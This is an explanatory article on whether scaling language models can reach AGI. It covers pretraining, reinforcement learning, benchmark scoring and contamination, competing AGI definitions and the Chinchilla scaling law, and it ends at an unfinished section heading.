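# Can scaling language models reach AGI? The plateau argument and the moving benchmarks

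## How language models are trained, run and tested

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from trillions of words of text, to predict which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models. For years their makers improved them mainly by making them larger and training them on more data. Researchers disagree about whether this will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across a broad range of cognitive tasks, or to a plateau short of it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, emphasized the model's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions.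 ARC Prize, the foundation that makes the test, reported the same score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and welcomed it as a major milestone, but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI."

### Pretraining

A model begins as a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, with random values. These numbers set the strength of the connections between simple computing units arranged in layers. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, which lets the model draw on the most relevant earlier parts of a passage when it predicts the next part.

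Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The correct answer is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label the data. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 1/4 gives a penalty of −ln(0.25), or about 1.39, and a probability of 1/2 gives about 0.69. The loss is the average penalty over the text. An algorithm then works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch of text.

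The companies with the most capable models publish few figures about this stage. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under EU law, selects the highest option on the form, "more than 10 trillion tokens". It lists web pages, material from partners, work commissioned from experienced professionals, and synthetic text from earlier OpenAI models.

Developers who release their models openly disclose more about them. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens of text. The model uses only 49 billion of those parameters for any one token, because it routes each token through a few of its many specialised blocks. Kimi (2026) describes another Chinese model, Kimi K3, as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters.

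Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. A common rule of thumb puts it at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters active per token and D the number of training tokens. Making a prediction costs about two operations per active parameter, and working out the corrections costs about four more. For the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion comes to roughly 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that sustained a quadrillion operations per second would need about 300 years for that, and ten thousand such chips about eleven days.

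The same calculation for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, gives 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's model therefore has nearly three times as many parameters but took only about one and a half times the compute. Total parameter counts are a poor guide to training compute. Chip counts are not much better without the running time. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, in its largest run so far, but that number alone is not enough to calculate the total compute.

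### Reinforcement learning

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may well continue with more questions, as many web pages do. Developers therefore train it further. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning, in which it makes attempts and learns from the rewards they receive.

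At first the rewards came mostly from human ratings of the model's answers. More and more now come from programs that check answers automatically, as they can in mathematics and coding. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* credits this kind of training with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use.

DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimization. In its usual form, the training program gives the model one problem and collects a group of attempts, say eight. A checker awards 1 to each correct attempt and 0 to the others. The program then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct attempt scores +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58.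 Training makes the tokens in correct attempts more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, instruction following and work as an agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools), and then trained a single model to match the specialists' predictions. NVIDIA merged more than ten specialists in a similar way.

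### Use with frozen weights

Once training ends, the developer freezes the model's weights. When a user enters a prompt, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks a token and appends it to the text. This repeats until the answer is complete. The conversation doesn't change the weights, so the model retains nothing from it afterward. The developer can still train the model further and release an updated version.

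During a conversation, a model uses its weights and the text in its context window, which is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. OpenAI's developer specification page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output, and a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. The model can use later news only if it is supplied in the window, for instance as a web search result.

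Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to work out an answer. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, or some 10¹¹ operations for the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, and the total grows with every token the model writes. Developers train models to use more inference compute by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Astra has five settings for how much of this reasoning it does, from "low" to "max". At OpenAI's list price of $50 per million output tokens, a 1,000-token answer costs five cents and one with 100,000 tokens of reasoning costs five dollars.

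Using more compute when a model answers can partly make up for its smaller size. DeepSeek also released a smaller version with 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. When allowed more reasoning, it came close to the larger version on reasoning tasks but stayed behind on tests of knowledge. This is roughly what one would expect, since extra steps can help with a proof but cannot retrieve a fact that the model never stored in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use, and less from model size alone. "Scaling" now refers to all three, so whether a claim that it has stopped or continues is right depends on which one is meant.

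### From one question to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The *International AI Safety Report* contains a riddle that can serve as an example of such a task, though it isn't from a benchmark. What is dark in the morning light, lives high up until it meets the grinder, and stays dry until it drowns?

The harness is the software around the model that feeds it input, stores its notes and gives it tools. It first adds instructions to the riddle, such as to put the final answer on the last line, and sends everything to the model. In the Report's example, which is adapted from real outputs, a model without a chain of thought immediately answers "sugar cube" and then explains why a sugar cube fits every clue. A reasoning model goes through the clues first, lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on a coffee bean. The harness then extracts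 the final answer and compares it with the answer key, scoring "coffee bean" as 1 and "sugar cube" as 0.

Somebody has to decide beforehand whether plain "coffee" would pass. This kind of rule also ignores the reasoning that led to the answer. The reasoning in the example is rather muddled, since the model writes that the pencil and the candle "seem to fit well" just before choosing the bean, but the answer still gets full marks.

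If the benchmark has 200 such riddles and the model solves 150, its score is 75%. With so few tasks, the standard error is about three percentage points, so a rival with 77% may be no better. The rule for counting attempts can change a score by far more than that. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks with one attempt at each and 99.2% with four. OpenAI's launch table also gives the best score at any effort setting for each test. Both practices are legitimate, but anyone comparing two companies' tables has to check that both companies calculated their scores the same way.

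Another problem is contamination, in which published questions spread across the web and end up in training data. Test-makers respond by publishing some tasks for practice and keeping others back as a held-out set. OpenAI worried that ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, might be contaminated. Astra scored 100% on it, but only 39.0% on a new version that OpenAI built from flaws of the preceding three months. The newer flaws may be harder, so the gap does not measure memorisation, but the 100% score was still a poor guide to how Astra would perform on new flaws.

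Keeping test questions out of the training data does not stop a model from benefiting from practice on similar ones. NVIDIA generated new exercises modelled on the training portions of many public benchmarks, not the test portions. When it added these exercises to a trial run, the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9, while average mathematics scores hardly changed. Some of the GPQA gain may come from better science ability and some from familiarity with the type of question, but the score alone is not enough to separate the two.

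Percentage scores also need a reference point, usually a human baseline. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and counted their moves. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the players who completed it. Because this excludes players who gave up, the baseline is somewhat more demanding than a typical person's performance.

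Astra's score also depended on its harness, the software used to run the model. It scored 99.9% with a setup that preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. Its best score was 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard harness, which carried over only the notes Astra wrote.

### Three claims about scaling

Arguments about whether language models can reach AGI often conflate three claims. The strongest is that scaling alone, meaning more of the same inputs, will be enough without a new method or architecture. Hardly anyone holds this claim in its pure form, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, comes closest. In February 2026 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute". On this view, a short list of ingredients matters, chiefly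 raw compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, and an objective that can keep scaling, and clever new techniques matter very little. But Amodei counts reinforcement learning among the things that developers scale. A stricter reader could reply that adding it to a text predictor was itself a new method, so its success supports a different claim.

That claim is that scaling combined with new methods will reach AGI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes 2020 to 2025 as the age of scaling and says that the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told a podcast that existing techniques might scale to AGI with some innovation, and put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%. We can't tell from a release like Astra whether Amodei or Sutskever is right, because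 OpenAI changed several things at once. It attributes the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making models act as their users intend), as well as to its largest training run. To distinguish the two claims, researchers need experiments that increase one input and keep the method fixed.

The third claim is that language models cannot be the core of AGI, whatever developers add to them. Its best-known defender is Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, whose startup AMI Labs is pursuing a different architecture. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a November article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, quoted him as saying that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. Taken literally, that statement is narrower than the third claim. OpenAI trained Astra on images as well as text, and someone who believes in scaling with new methods could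 accept LeCun's statement and still hold that belief. His broader position depends on his case against the architecture. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026, is also building an alternative, a system that learns from its own experience without imitating human data. But he does not predict that language models will fail. When he announced his company, he wrote that generative language and other forms of AI "will succeed in my absence".

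## What would count as artificial general intelligence

To check whether scaling will reach AGI, we first need to say what evidence would count. The term's history doesn't settle this, because it was coined twice with different meanings. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain and could take over essentially any operation that needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001 for the title of a book. The book defined AGI by a degree of self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created. Current definitions still differ in this way, with some based on what a system can do and others on how it learns.

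### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, the evidence has to come from workplaces, and exam scores are at best weak evidence. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd takes the definition to mean that you would prefer to hire an AI over a human for almost any job.

The Charter's definition doesn't specify whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages. It doesn't exclude physical work such as nursing or roofing, so a system without a body might never qualify. It also omits cost, although an AI lawyer that writes better contracts at ten times the fee would not replace many lawyers.

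These gaps became a business problem because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the attempts to make this condition testable. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement set the threshold at systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's "technology progress", and Willison concludes from this that the clause is dead.

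Accountants can check a profit figure, but profit is a poor sign of generality. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. This counts against the contract more than the Charter, because the Charter requires a system to outperform people at most valuable work, which the iPhone does not do. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* also objects to the Charter's approach. It accepts automating most valuable work as a useful goal but rejects it as a measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill at known tasks by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data.

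### Learning efficiency

That objection comes from François Chollet, who created the first ARC-AGI test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". This efficiency is relative to the system's priors (what it knows about the tasks before it starts), its experience (the practice it gets) and the generalization difficulty (how far the test situations depart from the practice situations). If two systems start with similar priors and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither could have known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

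Chollet made this precise with algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Let T be the shortest program that performs optimally on the practice situations, and S the shortest program that performs well enough on the test. The generalization difficulty is then

GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

where H(S) is the algorithmic complexity of S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it has T to work from. If S takes 1,000 bits to write down from scratch but only 300 bits starting from T, the difficulty is 0.3. If T already passes the test, the difficulty is close to zero, and success shows nothing about the system's ability to generalize. A system gets more credit for difficult generalization and less the more priors and experience it needed.

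No algorithm can find these shortest lengths in general, so nobody can calculate the measure for a real system. Tests such as ARC-AGI stand in for it, using puzzles that the system's developers have not seen and that assume only basic notions such as objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. ARC-AGI-3 also counts a player's moves to measure how much experience the player needed.

Chollet's paper sets no threshold for AGI. It treats general intelligence as a spectrum and does not claim to offer the "one true" definition. ARC Prize does set a threshold. Its short definition of AGI is a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. Its September 2026 report on Astra instead required the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". That wording is far more demanding, since "any skill" covers Mandarin and carpentry as well as puzzle games.

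In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. The doubt seems reasonable. Somebody who learns slowly but gains a deep command of many fields has something that most people would call intelligence, yet it counts for little in a pure efficiency measure.

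### Human percentiles

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues published in 2023, rates a system on how well it already performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and an "expert" system at least the 90th. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the full scale, which starts at level 0 with no AI, puts "virtuoso" systems at the 99th percentile, and ends at level 5 with systems that outperform every human. The framework classes the chess computer Deep Blue as a narrow virtuoso system.

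The comparison with skilled adults matters. Todd notes that a tax firm would never hire a randomly chosen person, so a model can beat such a person at tax law and still be of no use to the firm.

To count as general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills or knowing when to ask a human for clarification. The framework does not list the tasks, so two evaluators could apply it honestly and disagree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticize the framework for classifying systems only as narrow or general. They propose five levels of generality instead.

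Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose the missing list, naming ten faculties that research on human cognition suggests are important: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Evaluators would give the system and a large sample of people the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, then plot the system's percentile on each faculty, with no overall score.

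The comparison group is now a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system at the median of that group could be much worse at accounting than the median accountant, so "50th percentile" is a much lower bar here than in the 2023 framework.

In this scheme, a system that scores below the median on even one faculty has a significant cognitive weakness. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. Nobody could run the full protocol when they published it in March 2026. They found large gaps in the available tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and were working with academic researchers to build new ones.

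### How GPT-5 scored 57%

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its mental abilities. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by analysing which test results rise and fall together across people. They score an AI in ten areas, each worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI.

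| Area | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
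| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Simple tasks done quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each area divides into smaller tests with thresholds. Mathematics has five branches worth two points each, one for rudimentary and one for proficient ability. GPT-4 earned two points for arithmetic, one each for algebra and probability, and none for geometry or calculus, for a total of four. For induction, which is finding the rule behind a pattern, a model takes a well-known type of visual IQ test, once in words and once in pictures. Each time, it earns one point for reaching the human median and two for reaching the 90th percentile. GPT-5 got two of the four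 available points. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), an article by one of the definition's co-authors and an editor, reports that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on such puzzles when given text descriptions instead of images. Khoja and Hiscott suspect that the models had more trouble seeing the puzzles than solving them.

Some thresholds are all-or-nothing. A model gets four points if, without searching the web, it invents answers to fewer than 5% of the questions on SimpleQA, a factual quiz. GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30% and got zero, the same score a model at 6% would have got.

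Twelve of the 30 points that separate the two models come from vision, hearing and the parts of working memory that involve images. GPT-4, as tested, could not take in pictures or sound. Another 17 points come from mathematics, reasoning, and reading and writing, and one comes from general knowledge. The rise from 27% to 57% therefore reflects the ability to take in new kinds of input as well as better thinking, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate it as a single trend.

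The zero for long-term memory storage follows from how the models work. An evaluator tells the model a 3,000-word story, a phone number or the rules of a made-up cipher. After the model has had 48 hours' worth of other experiences, or a week's worth in some tests, the evaluator opens a new session without external tools and asks for the information back. Because the model's weights are frozen and the new session starts with an empty context window, the model has kept none of it. GPT-5 failed all three parts of the area (associations, the gist of stories and events, and exact recall), and a bigger model run in the same way would fail too.

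These scores are now out of date. In August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd expected the later GPT-5.4, with suitable software around it, to do better, especially on memory, but gave no score. At least one of GPT-5's zeros looks outdated, the one for adaptation, which is the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback and drop it when the rule changes. Hendrycks and colleagues relate that ability to ARC-AGI-3, which Astra has since nearly completed.

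### Jagged profiles

Researchers call a profile like GPT-5's, with full marks in some areas and zero in another, "jagged". People have uneven abilities too, but their scores on different cognitive tests are correlated, so a high score in one area is some evidence of ability in others. That inference is much less reliable for a machine.

One explanation, proposed in *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault and Griffiths, 2026), is that progress concentrates where training data and evaluation metrics are rich, and stalls where they are thin. Some brain functions shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, so a model trained on records of behaviour learns little about them. Common benchmarks also cover these functions poorly, so the deficits often escape notice. This hypothesis has not yet been confirmed by experiment, but it fits the Hendrycks table fairly well, since the internet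 contains plenty of worked mathematics but hardly any records of how one person's memory changes from day to day.

### A mathematician without a yesterday

The definitions come apart on a system that solves problems in research mathematics but keeps nothing it learned the day before.

A system that can do mathematical research but cannot store new memories is not AGI on the Hendrycks definition. It gets 10 points for mathematics, the same as GPT-5, because the scale stops at competition problems and undergraduate material and gives no extra credit for research. It gets zero for memory storage, so its total score could not exceed 90% even with full marks everywhere else.

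It also fails the test of Burnell and colleagues, who say that a system lagging behind humans in any one of the ten faculties clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. They also want a system to retain new knowledge and skills over time. The 2023 Levels framework is less clear, because it calls for learning new skills, and a system might learn one in the morning but lose it at midnight. Todd counts the failure to learn from longer experience among the metacognitive gaps that keep current systems below "competent AGI". On that reading, the mathematician is a brilliant narrow system, or at most an "emerging" general one.

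Chollet's formal measure assumes for simplicity that a system starts each new task with a blank state, so it does not penalize the system for forgetting earlier tasks. (Chollet notes that one could extend the model to lifelong learning.) The measure does heavily discount mathematical skill that comes from training data. If a system trained on most of the world's published proofs, only what it can do beyond the skill gained from that data counts in its favour. Chollet even classes a trained and frozen network as a "skill program", a product of intelligence, and reserves the term "intelligent system" for the process that trained it. That distinction is harder to apply to models that work out the rules of a new game within a single context window.

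ARC Prize's 2026 wording makes memory relevant again. Many human skills, such as playing the violin, take longer than a day to learn. A system that forgets what it learned each day could acquire them only if it needed less than a day.

Only the Charter's definition could count the AI mathematician as AGI despite its amnesia. That definition doesn't mention memory or learning, so the system would qualify if it outperformed people at most paid work using only written briefings. Its theorems don't show that it could, because most jobs reward knowledge of particular colleagues, clients and past mistakes, which a daily briefing may not replace.

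Letting the mathematician use a notebook would complicate several of these verdicts. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a system as a whole, including its built-in tools, although they concede that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system uses one strength to cover for a missing ability, such as a very long context window in place of lasting memory. They consider such workarounds brittle and too computationally demanding for tasks that build up context over days or weeks. With the notebook, the mathematician might therefore pass a memory test under Burnell and colleagues' approach but fail one under Hendrycks and colleagues'.

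### Weights and averages

A system could score 90% on the Hendrycks scale and still be unable to keep a job for a week, so critics can fairly question how useful the total score is. Some of the weights also look odd. Planning is worth one point, the same as drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight every area equally because they do not know which deserves more. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts results on other cognitive tests, which would justify giving it more weight, but that correlation may not hold in machines. They also acknowledge that an average can hide a serious weakness. They warn that a system scoring 90% but unable to store memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the score.

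No choice of weights could rank GPT-4 above GPT-5, because GPT-5 did at least as well in every area. The measured distance to AGI depends far more on the weights. Doubling the weight of memory storage lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to 52%. Its score would be 100% if only mathematics counted and 0% if only memory storage did.

Using the lowest score instead of the average would fix this, and it fits Khoja and Hiscott's view that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, which would hide the real progress between them. An average of 100% leaves no gaps, because every area must be complete, but a slightly lower average can still hide one. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028. Such a model could not score zero in any area, but it could still miss almost half the points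 in one.

Profiles only partly remove the difficulty. Burnell and colleagues still have to combine results from many tasks into one score for each faculty, and a memory score can mask a disabling gap just as a total score can.

### Human abilities as the yardstick

Another objection is that a list of human abilities is the wrong measure for a machine. One Hendrycks test concerns the Stroop effect, the delay in naming the ink color when the word "red" is printed in blue, and requires a delay of less than 90 milliseconds. That seems to have little to do with a machine's generality. A list of human abilities also leaves out machine abilities such as sensing distances with lasers or taking in text without seeing it.

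Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that does not depend on human abilities. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it to define progress as an increase in a system's expected performance across all computable tasks, or some other very broad set. The score is hypothetical because nobody can test a system on all computable tasks.

Chollet rejects this measure. The No Free Lunch theorem shows that all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged uniformly over every possible problem, so a measure has to give some problems more weight than others. Legg and Hutter favour simple problems, which gets around the theorem but is also a choice. Chollet favours tasks that matter to humans, because those are the only ones we can meaningfully assess. He adds that human intelligence is quite specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points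 on a map, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. He compares this to physical fitness, in that a fit person can run, swim and climb but would not survive on Venus.

This is a good argument for testing machines on human tasks, but a weaker one for testing them on the components of human cognition. Burnell and colleagues try to separate the two by testing what a system accomplishes and ignoring how, and they accept that some aspects of human cognition may prove irrelevant to machines. Mineault and Griffiths's argument gives another reason to keep a list of abilities from psychology. If developers improve mainly what they measure, the list can identify abilities they would otherwise overlook. A machine that fails such a test does not match humans, but it may still transform science or the economy. Todd makes the same point about systems that are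 superb at research but can't do most other jobs.

### What a finite test can show

"Any skill a human can" covers so many skills that one clear failure can refute the claim, but no number of successes can test them all. ARC Prize has openly used this asymmetry. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt called it a "falsifiable claim" that we lack AGI because humans can solve the ARC-AGI-3 games and AI cannot. His colleague Lukas Donkers added that solving them all would not show that we have it. Astra later came close to solving them all, and ARC Prize kept to that position, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

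A system that would fail 1% of the tasks in a large collection still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 drawn at random (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A perfect score on those 300 therefore rules out failure rates much above 1%, but not 1% itself, and the failures could all be tasks that require remembering something from last week. Nobody has a complete collection of human tasks to sample from, either. Test-makers use tasks they can write down and score, and Todd suspects that even 100% on the Hendrycks scale would fall short of AGI because some abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark.

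Doing well on varied, unpublished tasks checked by outsiders is still some evidence of general ability, because each kind of task a system passes leaves fewer areas where a weakness could go undetected. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a good score on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. They also advise evaluators to rephrase questions, in case the model has trained on close copies.

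A system that fails a test may still have the ability being tested, because the failure may have another cause. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on the harness. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged ARC puzzles without changing their logic and saw models' scores drop sharply, which suggests a problem with perception.

How much easier it is to refute a claim of AGI than to prove it also depends on the definition. Failure at one puzzle game can refute the claim that a system learns any skill a human can, but it doesn't weaken the claim that a system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, because "most" allows for exceptions and puzzle games are a negligible part of paid work. Refuting the Charter's version would require showing failure across a large part of the economy, which is nearly as much work as proving success.

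## What scaling laws predict, and whether the inputs will run out

Developers can forecast a model's loss better than anything else about it, but loss isn't part of any of the definitions of AGI. Before an expensive training run, they train a series of smaller models, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate it to the size they want to build. Researchers call this curve a scaling law. It supports the hope of reaching AGI by scaling only if a lower loss brings the right abilities and there is enough text, chips, electricity and money to keep lowering it.

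### A formula for the loss

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, and scaling never lowers it. After "she ordered a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable, and even a perfect model can only give each its proper probability. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, since even a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink as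 N and D grow.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term is 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or about 0.083, and its data term is 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.163. Adding E gives a predicted loss of about 1.94.

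Multiplying both inputs by ten takes about 100 times the compute. The size term falls by a factor of 2.2 and the data term by a factor of 1.9, so the loss drops to about 1.81. The part that scaling can reduce halves, from 0.25 to 0.12. Another hundredfold increase in compute would bring the loss to about 1.75. The first hundredfold increase raises the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token from 14% to 16%, and that probability could never exceed 18%.

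Both sides of the dispute can cite this result. Loss never suddenly stops falling, but each halving removes half as much loss as the one before and requires a hundred times as much compute.

The published constants were somewhat off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 data points recovered from the colours of the dots in one of the original figures. They traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early, and had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper.

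| | Published constants, Chinchilla | Published constants, ten times both inputs | Refit, Chinchilla | Refit, ten times both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Size term | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Loss | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

The totals differ little, but the refit puts the floor at about 1.82, just above the loss that the published constants predict for the larger model. Nobody can measure the floor directly, because that would take an ideal predictor. Estimates of how much loss can still be removed therefore depend heavily on the fit.

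The larger model in the example also has more than 40 times as many parameters as any model in the original data. *Skaling* (2026) compares the formula with a newer one on such extrapolations. The newer formula had about a sixth of the older one's error on the most distant predictions when both were fitted to only part of one set of training runs. The two did almost equally well when fitted to the whole set. Forecasts from a few small runs can go wrong even when the formula fits those runs closely.

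The formula has been more useful for dividing a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about 3.2 times, and they trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. Their published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues removed this contradiction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found Hoffmann and colleagues' advice robust.

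### From a lower loss to an ability

DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times as much text. The formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss should be only about 0.05 lower. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. On average, 73 forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, which Chinchilla beat more than a year early. It did better than Gopher in 51 subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

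Nobody could have used the formula to predict the size of that gain or the four exceptions. The formula predicts loss, which is an average over all the tokens in the text. A token that decides whether a proof is valid counts as much as a comma, so a model's loss can fall a lot without the model getting better at proofs, and the model can get much better at proofs while its loss barely changes.

This gap between loss and ability led to a dispute over "emergent" abilities. Some researchers reported skills, such as arithmetic with long numbers, that seemed absent in small models but appeared abruptly above a certain size. Others replied that the scoring rule often produces the jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns a point only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, solves 0.1% of the problems. If it gets 80% of tokens right,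 it solves 11%, which rises to 35% at 90% and 60% at 95%. Steady progress on single tokens therefore looks sudden under this rule, while a rule that gave partial credit would show a more gradual rise.

The reply explains many of the jumps, but they can still cause problems. Someone who needs the whole arithmetic answer to be right still sees a sudden improvement, and a developer who knows only the loss can't predict the model size at which it will happen.

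Some abilities don't depend on the loss. A model with frozen weights would score zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-5 did, even if its loss were as low as possible. Scaling laws are good evidence that larger training runs will produce models that predict text better, but much weaker evidence that they will lead to AGI, if the definition includes lasting memory.

### Whether text will run out

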